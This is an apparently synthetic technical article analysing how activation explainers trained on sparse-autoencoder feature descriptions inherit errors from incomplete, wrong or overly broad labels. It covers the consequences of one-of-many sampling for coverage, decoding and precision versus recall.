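# How activation explainers inherit errors from incomplete and noisy interpretability labels

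## Activation explainers and where their training labels come from

Activation explainers are language models trained to describe another network's internal state in words. An explainer takes in a vector of numbers copied from inside that network, often with a question, and writes a short text about it, such as "references to France". Explainers are used in interpretability, the part of AI research that studies what trained networks compute and how. This work took its present form in *LatentQA*, where Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) posed the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in natural language and trained a language model to do it.

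Such training needs pairs of vectors and texts that describe them. Nobody has a stock of vectors with known meanings, so another language model usually writes the descriptions from indirect evidence, and some of them are wrong. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer on such descriptions and warn that it may inherit their errors. How many of these errors an explainer inherits depends on how its developers assemble the pairs and what is wrong with the descriptions.

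### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token position. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as $h$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model whose activations several explainers interpret, $d$ is 4,096.

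Each of those 4,096 numbers means little on its own. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it spreads each concept over many coordinates. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the space, and researchers call a direction meant to represent one concept a feature.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, with one number for every feature in the dictionary and nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the features, each multiplied by its number:

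$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero, either by penalizing their size or by setting a fixed limit on how many can be nonzero.

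The features with $z_i$ above zero form the active set of that activation, and $k$ is their number. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a small text classifier whose activations have 768 numbers. The SAE's dictionary has 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active at once. Larger SAEs have larger active sets. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,000 features on the open model Qwen3-8B and found about 80 active on an average token, so a text that names only one of them leaves out about 79 others.

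The dictionary also has faults. Because $\hat{h}$ only approximates $h$, the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct belongs to no feature and never gets a description. Some features fire on several unrelated concepts or in no clear pattern (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*), so no short phrase could describe them correctly.

### How a feature gets its description

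An SAE's features are numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly the feature fires on each token, and select the passages where it fires most. They mark the tokens it fires on and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

Labeling prompts vary in their format and instructions. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for labeling features, puts delimiters around the most active tokens, whereas earlier work listed every token with its activation value. One prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also includes passages that did not activate the feature. The model must state, in one concise phrase, the most specific property that the activating passages share and the others lack. The instructions in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*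 (2026) also call for a specific label, but not one so specific that most of the examples no longer fit it.

This costs far less than human annotation. Karvonen and colleagues obtained descriptions of about 60,000 features for roughly $1,000. But each description is a guess based on a few passages that activate the feature most strongly, so it can fit those passages and fail on weaker activations that the labelling model was not shown. The passages also tend to share more than one property. If a feature's top passages are all dated news reports, "newspaper prose" and "names of months" fit them equally well, and the labelling model has to choose one.

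Many of the results appear on Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing SAE features. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generates the platform's default descriptions, according to *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Several research groups train their explainers on these descriptions, so separately developed explainers can share the same mistakes.

### One direction and its description

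An invented example helps distinguish the training schemes. In the sentence "The court in Lyon postponed the hearing until March", suppose four features are active in the activation $h$ at the word "hearing".

| Feature | Strength | What it responds to | Its description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | court proceedings | "court hearings and trials" |
| B | 3 | French cities | "places and locations" |
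| C | 2 | something put off until later | "delays and postponements" |
| D | 1 | newspaper prose | "names of months" |

Leaving aside the SAE's error, $h = b_{\text{dec}} + 5v_A + 3v_B + 2v_C + v_D$. The descriptions of A and C are right. B's is true but far too broad. D's is false, because its strongest passages happened to carry dates. (The month in this sentence does not rescue it: a language model reads from left to right, and at "hearing" it has not yet reached "March".)

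In the simplest scheme, each training input is a single feature's direction and the target is that feature's description. The example therefore yields four pairs, from ($v_A$, "court hearings and trials") to ($v_D$, "names of months"), none of which includes the sentence or the activation $h$.

An explainer normally reads text, so the vector needs a way in. Developers put a placeholder token in the prompt and alter the explainer's own internal state at that position. In the formula of Karvonen and colleagues, which He and colleagues adopt for single directions, the state $h_p$ at the placeholder becomes

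$$h_p' = h_p + \|h_p\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

after the second layer. The scaling gives every injected vector the same length as the state already there. The explainer then learns to write the target text $y$ by minimising the cross-entropy $-\log p(y \mid v)$, which means that training raises the probability of exactly those words in exactly that order. Nothing in this loss compares $y$ with the network under study. "Names of months" counts for as much as "court hearings and trials".

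Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tune explainers on SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, with Neuronpedia descriptions as targets, and call these descriptions ground truth. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter in front of it. In its simplest useful form, the adapter multiplies each input vector by one learned number and adds a learned bias vector, for a total of 4,097 trainable values on Llama-3.1-8B.

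Meng and colleagues use between 12,000 and 48,000 pairs per SAE for their main comparisons, and select them more strictly. A language model scores each candidate on whether the passages share a coherent pattern, whether the description is specific, and whether the passages support it, and they discard those with low scores. He and colleagues begin with unfiltered Neuronpedia pairs and add a later stage that uses feedback from the network. The system in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also trains on single directions, from a dictionary of two million features, but generates example passages instead of descriptions.

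A single-direction pair contains only one feature, so its label can't leave out any others. Omissions occur at the level of the dictionary, where a feature that fails the filter never enters training. The drawback is that people who want to inspect a model usually have full activations, which add dozens of features together, and this kind of explainer hasn't been trained on any. Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues both still test their explainers on full activations, as a case outside the training data.

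### A full activation and one description from its active set

A developer could close that gap by training on full activations from the start. In this method, called one-of-many sampling, the developer would run the model on ordinary text, take an activation, pass it through the SAE to get the set of active features, pick one of them at random, and use its description as the target.

In the example, the input is now $h$, which contains all four features, and each of the four descriptions is equally likely to be the target. If C is drawn, the training pair is ($h$, "delays and postponements"), and A, B and D are missing labels, meaning active features that the target does not name. When a similar activation comes up later, D may be drawn instead, making the target "names of months".

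An active feature's selection rate, called its propensity in statistics, is the probability that the target names it. If the target names one of the $k$ active features, drawn uniformly, each has a selection rate of $1/k$, which is 1/4 here and about 1/80 for an average token in the SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues. A developer could also weight the draw by strength, which would give A a selection rate of 5/11 and D a rate of 1/11.

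As of December 2026, no published explainer appears to use one-of-many sampling on full activations, so the scheme can only be analysed as a design. The most similar experiment is in *Steering Awareness* (2025), which adds the vector of one concept (such as "London") to a model's activations and fine-tunes the model to detect the addition and name the concept. The target leaves out much else that the activation holds, but it is always the concept the experimenters added, rather than one picked at random from those already there.

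Besides SAE features, Pepper and colleagues use topic vectors, which they make by taking the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracting the average activation across topics. Each vector has about 15 to 20 descriptions. These differ in wording and detail but all describe the same topic, so sampling one never leaves out a different concept.

The design is still a natural choice. Public SAEs already supply the active sets, and Neuronpedia supplies the descriptions. The input is the kind users will later provide, and the target keeps the short format that single-direction explainers have learned to produce. One activation can also appear in up to $k$ different pairs without new labelling. The obvious alternative, a target that lists every description in the active set, would contain about 80 unordered phrases per token for Qwen3-8B, including any incorrect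 descriptions.

### A full activation with a question and its answer

LatentQA does not use features. Pan and colleagues take a prompt (the stimulus) and put an instruction (the control) in front of it, such as an order to talk like a pirate. A GPT model writes questions and answers about the control. The explainer, a copy of the model under study, receives activations from the stimulus and learns to give those answers. The abstract of the conference version of *LatentQA* calls the resulting dataset "pseudo-labeled", which is apt because the answers follow from the written instruction, whether or not the activations still carry that information.

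Karvonen and colleagues expanded this into the method that most later work starts from. They train their explainers, called Activation Oracles, on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Target | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | a free answer | the LatentQA dataset |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 336,000 | "Yes" or "No" | labels in seven existing datasets |
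| Context prediction | 600,000 | the tokens before or after the activations | the text itself |

Free-form answers written by a language model make up only about 6% of the mixture. The yes/no questions cover properties such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. Where a dataset lists only correct labels, Karvonen and colleagues swap in an incorrect one for a random half of the examples, so that "No" is about as common as "Yes". Context prediction needs no labeller because the right answer is already in the text. The passages to predict are 1 to 20 tokens long according to the paper's main text, but 1 to 50 according to its appendix.

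The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and from either a single token or a run of neighbouring tokens. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one H100 processor.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried descriptions of SAE features as extra training data. They kept about 45,000 that had passed an automatic test and derived four yes/no questions from each. The input in these trials was always a single feature vector rather than a full activation. The benefits were mixed, and they left this data out of the final training recipe. A standard Activation Oracle therefore doesn't directly inherit errors from feature descriptions.

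For the activation at "hearing", a yes/no question might ask whether the text is about sport, with the target "No". An open question about the topic might have the target "a court case", and context prediction would have the target "until March". None of these targets uses the SAE or the four descriptions. A yes/no answer covers only one property. The open answer omits Lyon and the delay, but which omissions matter depends on the question.

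The answer in a question-and-answer pair can be true of the text but missing from the activation. For example, a question may ask why the court postponed the hearing, when the answer, "the judge was ill", appears two paragraphs after the point where the activation was taken. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, similarly think that LatentQA's answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations. They keep the rest of the recipe's outline but replace these questions with new ones about the model's own later reasoning. A language model picks questions whose answers the earlier activations could plausibly hold. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains on 950,000 questions and answers about source texts to explain one model's activations with another model.

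### Three defects and three questions

Two of the example's three defects are in the descriptions. The third, a missing label, comes from the pairing. Even if every description in the dictionary were perfect, one-of-many sampling would still leave $k-1$ features unnamed in each target.

A wrong description, as with D, does not fit what its feature responds to, while an overly general one, like B's, fits its feature but also many others. He and colleagues report a real case from the model Gemma-2-9B. One feature fires strongly on a passage about the Dart programming language's core library, but its Neuronpedia description refers to coding syntax and elements related to web development. A passage about an HTML template, written to match that description, did not activate the feature at all. Descriptions this broad lead to description collision, in which several features have the same or nearly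 the same description.

How much these defects matter depends on what the explainer is used for. They can bias its probabilities, making them differ from the truth in a systematic direction that more data of the same kind would not correct. D's description could cause such a bias, as could drawing strong features more often than weak ones. The explainer can also miss active features. Coverage of the active set measures this as the share of active features that the output names. For $h$, the output "court hearings and trials" is entirely correct but has a coverage of 1/4.

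Training is consistent for a given measure if, with unlimited data, it reaches the best possible predictor by that measure. The choice of measure matters because a predictor can be the best by one measure and poor by another. For example, an explainer might write one description per activation and be measured by how often it matches the target under uniform one-of-many sampling. The four descriptions for $h$ are all different, so no explainer can match more than a quarter of the targets for $h$ on average. An explainer that always writes "court hearings and trials" for $h$ reaches that limit, but it will leave out the other three features however long training continues.

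## Theory: what an explainer learns from one description drawn from many

An explainer that always writes "court hearings and trials" for $h$ matches its training targets as often as any explainer can. But developers train explainers to minimize cross-entropy, and three times in four the target is a description to which this explainer gives probability zero. Since $-\log 0$ is infinite, so is its expected loss. To keep the loss finite, an explainer has to give all four descriptions some probability.

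### From the loss to the mixture

Take an activation $h$ with $k$ active features, and assume for now that their descriptions $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are all different. The developer draws one of them uniformly as the target. If the explainer gives the complete text $y_i$ probability $q_i$, its average loss on $h$ is

$$L(h) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log q_i$$

The $q_i$ are probabilities of different texts, so they add up to at most 1. The logarithm is concave, which means that an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

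$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\log q_i \;\le\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} q_i\Big) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{k}$$

Both steps are equalities only if all the $q_i$ are equal and add up to 1. The loss is therefore lowest at $q_i = 1/k$, where it equals $\log k$. For the four features at "hearing", an even split gives a loss of 1.39 (in natural logarithms), while putting 0.7 on "court hearings and trials" and 0.1 on each of the others gives 1.82.

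The result doesn't depend on the descriptions being different or on the draw being even. Write $p^*(y \mid h)$ for the probability that the target is $y$, however the developer draws it, and $p_\theta(y \mid h)$ for the explainer's probability. Then

$$L(h) = H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term is the entropy of the targets, which training cannot change. The second measures how far the explainer's distribution is from the targets' distribution, and is zero only when they match. *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition for models that learn from solutions written by different methods. Li, Song and colleagues note that conflicting targets create no conflict in the objective, because one model can represent the whole mixture.

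One-of-many sampling is thus consistent for the mixture of descriptions, meaning that with unlimited data, enough capacity and successful optimisation, the explainer writes each active feature's description with probability $1/k$. It is not consistent for the set of active features, because no training target lists more than one and so the explainer doesn't learn to list them all. With 50 distinct descriptions, the loss can't fall below $\log 50 \approx 3.91$ per description, so an explainer whose loss levels off there is fully trained.

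Language models come close to such mixtures in practice. Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on search problems, pairing each problem with one breadth-first and one depth-first solution, without marking which was which. Models with at least 4 billion parameters used the two methods nearly equally often when trained on at least 20,000 solutions. The smallest model, and larger ones trained on little data, used depth-first search more often. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) mixed transcripts from twenty policies for when to answer and when to refuse, and no single policy dominated the fine-tuned model. Both mixtures are easier to learn than one of 50 phrases that change from one activation to the next. The target in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) is more like an explainer's,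 because each sentence contains three concepts (a subject, a verb and an object) and each gets probability 1/3.

Repeated training on a small dataset can undo this. In ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, each with a single reference solution, *TMS* (2026) found that the first answer improved while the variety of answers fell sharply. The same could happen to an explainer if the developer draws one description per activation at the start and trains on the same pairs many times, because a large enough explainer can memorise which description went with which activation. Pepper and colleagues saw such memorisation on single feature directions, where their largest adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on its training pairs and 1.74 on new ones. Drawing a new description for each activation on every pass would keep the training target a mixture of descriptions.

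### How much of the active set the outputs name

With 50 distinct descriptions, one output names at most one feature in 50, a coverage of 2%. A user can of course ask again. Each new sample misses a given feature with probability 0.98, and $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $0.98^n$. (*Explorative Modeling* (2026) uses the general form, $(1-w)^n$ for an outcome of weight $w$, for a different kind of generative model.) The expected coverage after $n$ samples is then

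$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^n$$

For $k = 50$ and $n = 50$, this is about 64%. Fifty samples leave out more than a third of the set because many repeat an earlier description.

Seeing all 50 takes much longer. Once the user has seen $j$ descriptions, the next sample is new with probability $(50-j)/50$, so the average wait is $50/(50-j)$ samples. Adding up the waits gives

$$50\Big(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{50}\Big) \approx 225$$

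The first 25 descriptions take about 34 samples and the other 25 about 191. The last one alone takes 50.

Real active sets are often larger than 50, as with the 80 or so features per token in the SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) gives an average below 300 for its three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which has 34 million features. The same formulas give these figures:

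| Active features | Coverage of one output | Expected coverage of 50 outputs | Average number of outputs to see all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 225 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 47% | 397 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 15% | 1,885 |

A correct explainer of this kind also looks unreliable, because five samples from a 50-way mixture name five different features 81% of the time. Someone who checks for agreement among samples would conclude that the explainer is guessing, even though every answer may be right. Agreement is a sensible check for Pepper and colleagues' topic vectors, because all the descriptions of a vector concern the same topic. When they gave their adapter the vector for a prompt about propagating gradients back through a neural network, all five samples described backpropagation or automatic differentiation in neural networks, in slightly different words. Samples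 should agree like this when the mixture is over paraphrases, but not when it is over concepts.

A low probability from the explainer is weak evidence that a description is wrong. A description with probability 0.02 may belong to a feature that is certainly active alongside 49 others, or to one that has a 2% chance of being the only active feature. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary text generation. If some training sentences continue with "begin" and others with "start", the model divides its probability between them, so neither gets a high score although both are correct.

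Beam search avoids the repeats by extending several partial texts in parallel and keeping the most probable ones, instead of sampling. For a perfectly trained explainer with 50 distinct descriptions, 50 beams are enough to recover the whole set, because at most 50 partial texts have positive probability at any step. Real models give some probability to texts outside the set, so recovering the whole set takes more beams.

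Keyphrase generation gives an idea of how many outputs a model may need to recover several correct answers for one input. One common method, One2One, pairs a document with one keyphrase at a time, although it trains on all of the document's keyphrases rather than one drawn at random. *An Empirical Study on Neural Keyphrase Generation* (2020) runs such models with 200 beams, though most documents have fewer than ten keyphrases. For keyphrases that don't appear word for word in the document, the better of two architectures recovered only 14% within its top 50 outputs, averaged over the test sets. These keyphrases are harder to generate than ones the model can copy from the document, but an explainer can't copy its descriptions from its input either.

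### Shared descriptions and shared opening words

So far every feature has had its own description. Suppose instead that five of the 50 respond to French cities, street addresses, river valleys, ports and regional capitals respectively, and that the labelling model described all five as "places and locations". The target is the same phrase whichever of the five the developer draws, so its probability is 5/50, or 0.10. The other 45 descriptions stay at 0.02 each.

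Many users decode greedily, always taking the most probable option. Without the collision, 50 options would tie, and tiny fitting errors would determine which one greedy decoding produced. With the collision, it always produces "places and locations", the vaguest description in the set, because that description is vague enough to fit five features.

Sampling at a low temperature is partway to greedy decoding, since it raises each probability to a power and rescales. If all the descriptions begin with different words, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and the shared description comes up 36% of the time instead of 10%, rising to 99% at a temperature of 0.2.

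The training loss does not reveal this problem. With the collision, the lowest achievable loss is 3.75, compared with 3.91 for 50 distinct descriptions, because repeated targets are easier to predict. If two dictionaries have equally large active sets, the one with more collisions will tend to have the lower loss. Audits would be needed to measure how common collisions are.

The reverse happens when the labelling model words one concept in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that answers with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a wrong answer can score higher than the right one. Suppose ten other features in the active set all concern court proceedings, but each is worded differently and has probability 0.02. Together they have probability 0.20, twice that of "places and locations", but greedy decoding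 still reports the places. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines a prediction that avoids this effect by adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning before choosing. That rule would select court proceedings.

Explainers write one token at a time, and this brings in a further distortion. Let 12 of the 50 features have different descriptions that all begin with "references to", and treat each word as one token:

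| Features | Their descriptions | Probability of the first word | Probability of each full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | all different, all starting "references to" | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 5 | all "places and locations" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 33 | all different, each with its own first word | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding now starts with "references", which has probability 0.24. Only 12 descriptions remain possible. The general rule, which Li, Song and colleagues write out for mixtures of strategies, is to weight each source by how probable it made the words so far. Here, each of the 12 descriptions gets a weight of 1/12. If three of them continue with "legal" and the other nine with nine different words, greedy decoding picks "legal" next, with probability 3/12. Those three descriptions are then tied at 1/3 each, and greedy decoding finishes with one of them. The finished description has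 probability $0.24 \times \tfrac{3}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.02$, a fifth of the probability of "places and locations". Greedy decoding selects it only because other descriptions happen to start the same way.

This doesn't affect ordinary sampling, which still produces each of the 12 descriptions 2% of the time. It does affect sampling at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of starting with "references" rises from 24% to 71%.

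No choice of decoder solves the problem in general. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, assume a model that has learned the true next-token probabilities perfectly and ask which decoding methods are optimal for which goals. Random sampling reproduces the true distribution over whole texts. Greedy decoding finds the most probable whole text only for some distributions, and no polynomial-time method is optimal for all of them. An explainer's user has to choose between a random member of the active set and a fixed output that depends partly on how the labelling model phrased its descriptions.

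### Crowded active sets

The SAE computes the active set from $h$ by a fixed formula, so $h$ fully determines it. The explainer receives less information, because Pepper and colleagues scale every input vector to length one, and the usual injection formula also discards the original length. Two activations with the same direction can have different active sets, because a weak feature may pass the SAE's threshold only in the longer one. A finite explainer also can't reproduce the SAE's encoder perfectly, so it will treat alike some activations that the SAE distinguishes.

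In such cases the best the explainer can do is average over the possible sets. Suppose that, as far as it can tell, the active set is $\{a, b, c\}$ with probability 0.6 and $\{d\}$ with probability 0.4. The target is $a$ only if the first set is the real one and the draw then picks $a$ from the three:

$$q_a = 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2, \qquad q_d = 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

The explainer writes $d$ twice as often as $a$, and greedy decoding always writes $d$. Yet $a$ is active with probability 0.6 and $d$ only with probability 0.4. In general, for an uncertain active set $S$,

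$$q_i = P(i \text{ active}) \times \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{|S|} \;\middle|\; i \text{ active}\right]$$

The second factor is a penalty for appearing alongside many other descriptions. More data won't remove it, because $q$ minimises the loss.

This problem is known from document and image tagging, where a system chooses a few labels from thousands or millions. Some popular tools, including the text classifier fastText, pick one of each document's correct labels at random and train on it as if it were the only one. Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2018), in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification*, proved that this "pick-one-label" heuristic isn't a consistent estimator of the probability that a label is correct. In their counterexample, the correct set is $\{1\}$ with probability 0.1, $\{1, 2\}$ with probability 0.5 and $\{3\}$ with probability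 0.4. Label 1 is correct 60% of the time and label 3 only 40%, but the heuristic scores label 1 at 0.35 and label 3 at 0.40.

Active sets don't have to differ as much as three to one for the order to flip. Let the explainer be unsure between a set of $m$ features, with probability $p$, and a smaller one of $n$ features that has none in common with it. Each feature of the larger set gets $p/m$ and each of the smaller one $(1-p)/n$. The less likely features come out ahead whenever

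$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.6$ the threshold is 1.5, so 100 features against 60 would be enough.

The order of the features stays correct in two situations. The first is when every active set has the same size $k$. The penalty is then the same for all features, and $q_i$ is $P(i \text{ active})/k$. An SAE that always keeps exactly $k$ features has this property. The SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues fix the number only on average over a batch, so crowding can affect them. With any SAE, a developer who leaves poorly described features out of the draw also makes the set sizes unequal again. Wydmuch and colleagues prove the second case, in which the labels are independent of each other given the input, though the scores themselves are still wrong. SAE features are unlikely to meet this condition, because an explainer that can't tell whether a passage is about a trial will be unsure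 about a whole group of legal features at once.

### Why this suits recall and not precision

Whether the preference for $d$ is a mistake depends on the measure. Researchers usually judge a ranked list of labels by precision@k and recall@k, where $k$ is the length of the list. Because $k$ already stands for the size of the active set here, let $m$ be the length of the list and $T_m$ the $m$ top-ranked features. Precision is the share of the listed features that are active, and recall the share of the active features that are listed:

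$$\text{precision@}m = \frac{|T_m \cap S|}{m}, \qquad \text{recall@}m = \frac{|T_m \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Recall is the same quantity as coverage of the active set. For a list of one, the crowded example gives these expected values:

| Feature named | Expected precision@1 | Expected recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.6 | $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2$ |
| $d$ | 0.4 | $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ |

The recall column always equals the explainer's probabilities, because naming $a$ covers a third of the active set when $a$ is active, and a uniform draw also picks $a$ a third of the time when $a$ is active. A fully trained explainer therefore gives every description a probability equal to its expected coverage. This includes descriptions shared by several features, if an output counts as naming every feature with that description. "Places and locations" then has a coverage of 10%, the highest possible for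 a single output in that example, though this reflects how coverage is measured more than how good the phrase is.

In *Multilabel reductions*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019) proved the general result. They compared five ways of reducing a problem with several correct labels to problems with a single label or a yes/no answer, and worked out what each optimises. Training on one correct label picked at random ranks the labels correctly for recall@k. Training on all of an example's labels, each weighted by one over their number, also does this, with the same average loss as the random draw and less noise. Training on all the labels at full weight, or on a separate yes/no question for every label, ranks them correctly for precision@k. No method can be optimal for both, except in special cases such as when every example has the same number of correct labels.

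The choice between these methods can come down to how a developer assembles the training data. A developer who takes each activation once and draws one of its features gets the recall version. One who lists every pair of an activation and an active feature, shuffles the pairs and trains on all of them gets the precision version, because crowded activations contribute more pairs (the same as weighting each draw by $k$). In the crowded example, the second developer's explainer gives $a$ a probability of $0.6/2.2 \approx 0.27$ and $d$ one of $0.4/2.2 \approx 0.18$, where 2.2 is the expected number of active features. This is the right order for precision. Anyone who receives a finished dataset with one description per activation needs to know how the descriptions were drawn, since Menon and colleagues show that the same kind of data can serve different measures, or neither, depending on the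 draw.

Precision seems the better fit for someone who reads one output and acts on it, as in an audit, because they need the named feature to be active. Recall is more useful to someone collecting many outputs for an overview. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the $m$ most probable descriptions are the best list of length $m$. With 50 distinct descriptions and a known active set, the best list of five covers only 10% of them.

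Other measures need the plain probability that each feature is active, which the mixture doesn't give. For example, Wydmuch and colleagues note that naming every label with a probability above 0.5 minimises the number of labels wrongly included or left out. This rule names none of the features when applied to the mixture for 50 active features.

The experiments agree with the theory, though none involves explainers. Menon and colleagues built an artificial dataset with ten labels in which some queries have several correct answers and others only one. Training on all labels at full weight gave better precision, while the weighted version gave better recall. They didn't test the random draw itself. On artificial data, Wydmuch and colleagues found that pick-one-label matched their own method when the labels were independent and did significantly worse when they weren't.

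Their results on real data are more striking but harder to interpret. On a set of Wikipedia articles with about 500,000 possible labels, their system's top label was correct 64% of the time, against 33% for fastText with pick-one-label. The two systems also differ in how they arrange the labels, weight the words and regularise the model, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the heuristic.

### Drawing features in proportion to their strength

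If the developer weights the draw by strength instead, the selection rate of feature $i$ becomes

$$w_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_{j} z_j}$$

and the derivation goes through as before, with $w_i$ in place of $1/k$. At "hearing", the explainer's probabilities therefore run from 5/11 for A's description down to 1/11 for D's. Each probability now equals the expected share of the total strength that the output accounts for, so training is consistent for a strength-weighted version of coverage.

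This has some advantages. If the descriptions are distinct, the most probable one belongs to the strongest feature, so a decoder that looks for it no longer relies on errors of fit to break a tie. Collisions matter less when the features involved are weak. If five features of strength 1 share a description, it is only as probable as the description of a single feature of strength 5. Crowding changes too, because a feature's share now depends on the total strength of its set and not on the number of features in it. If $a$ has strength 6 while $b$ and $c$ each have strength 1, then $q_a = 0.6 \times \tfrac{6}{8} = 0.45$, and $a$ overtakes $d$, but $q_b$ and $q_c$ each fall from 0.2 to 0.075.

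The drawback of drawing descriptions in proportion to feature strength is that weak features are sampled less often. At "hearing", seeing all four descriptions takes 13.5 samples on average, compared with 8.3 under the uniform draw. In a larger set of 50 features, where ten are five times as strong as the other 40, fifty samples cover 53% of the set instead of 64%, and seeing every description takes about 385 samples instead of 225.

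## Theory: features that are never named and features that always occur together

So far, every active feature has had some chance of being the target. But in real feature dictionaries, some features have no usable description, so they can never be the target. A second problem is that an explainer can match the mixture of descriptions perfectly without learning which part of the activation each description refers to. Different branches of learning theory cover these two problems.

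### Several true labels, one of them shown

Partial-label learning seems, from its name, to be the theory for one-of-many sampling. In partial-label learning, each training example comes with a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct, and the learner has to work out which. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) gives the example of a photograph of several people with a caption that lists their names but doesn't match them to faces, so each face has several candidate names and one true name.

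The descriptions at "hearing" don't compete like this, because the activation contains court proceedings, a French city and a delay at once. The target names only one of them. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) defines this setting for images. Each image has several correct labels, but the training data show only one, and the status of all the others is unknown. The paper mentions a wildlife dataset with many photographs of insects on plants, each labelled with only one species.

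The simplest way to train on such data is to treat every missing label as negative. Cole and colleagues call this the "assume negative" loss and point out that the assumption is right for almost all labels, since an image contains few of the possible objects. The assumption would be right even more often for an explainer. If 80 of 65,000 features are active and the target names one, it is wrong about 79 of the other 64,999, or 0.12%. But those 79 are the features a user wants to hear about, and Cole and colleagues found in their experiments that even a few false negatives could hurt performance significantly.

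Cross-entropy training contains a version of this assumption. Raising the probability of one text leaves less for all others, including descriptions of other active features. Those descriptions regain probability only when a later sampled label names their features.

### Selection rates

The same data are simpler to consider one feature at a time. For feature C, an activation's target is either "delays and postponements" or something else. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that an example may have no label because it lacks the property, or because it has the property but the labelling process didn't select it. For example, a patient with no diabetes diagnosis in their medical records may not have the disease or may never have been tested.

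Let $h$ stand for whatever the explainer can see of the activation, and let $e_i(h)$ be the selection rate of feature $i$, the probability that the target names it if it is active. The target never names an inactive feature, so

$$P(\text{target names } i \mid h) = P(i \text{ active} \mid h)\; e_i(h)$$

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) assumes that the selection rate is a constant $c$ for every example that has the property. Dividing the probability that a feature is named by $c$ then gives the probability that it is active.

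With $c = 1/50$, C's description gets 0.02 for an activation in which C is certainly active, and 0.01 for one in which C is active with probability 0.5. The activations are still ranked correctly, because dividing all the numbers by the same constant doesn't change their order. But to name every feature that is more likely active than not, the threshold has to be $0.5c$, which is 0.01 here, instead of 0.5.

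Elkan and Noto also show how to estimate an unknown $c$ by averaging the trained classifier's output over labeled examples. In a simulation where one in five positive examples was labeled, averaging over 20 labeled examples gave an estimate of 0.193. The method relies on the classifier's probabilities being accurate, but a finite model trained on finite data only approximates the true probabilities.

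If each feature is selected at a constant rate, the order of activations for that feature doesn't change. But an explainer's user sees the order of features within one activation, where a less likely feature can outrank a more likely one if their selection rates differ, as happened with crowded active sets.

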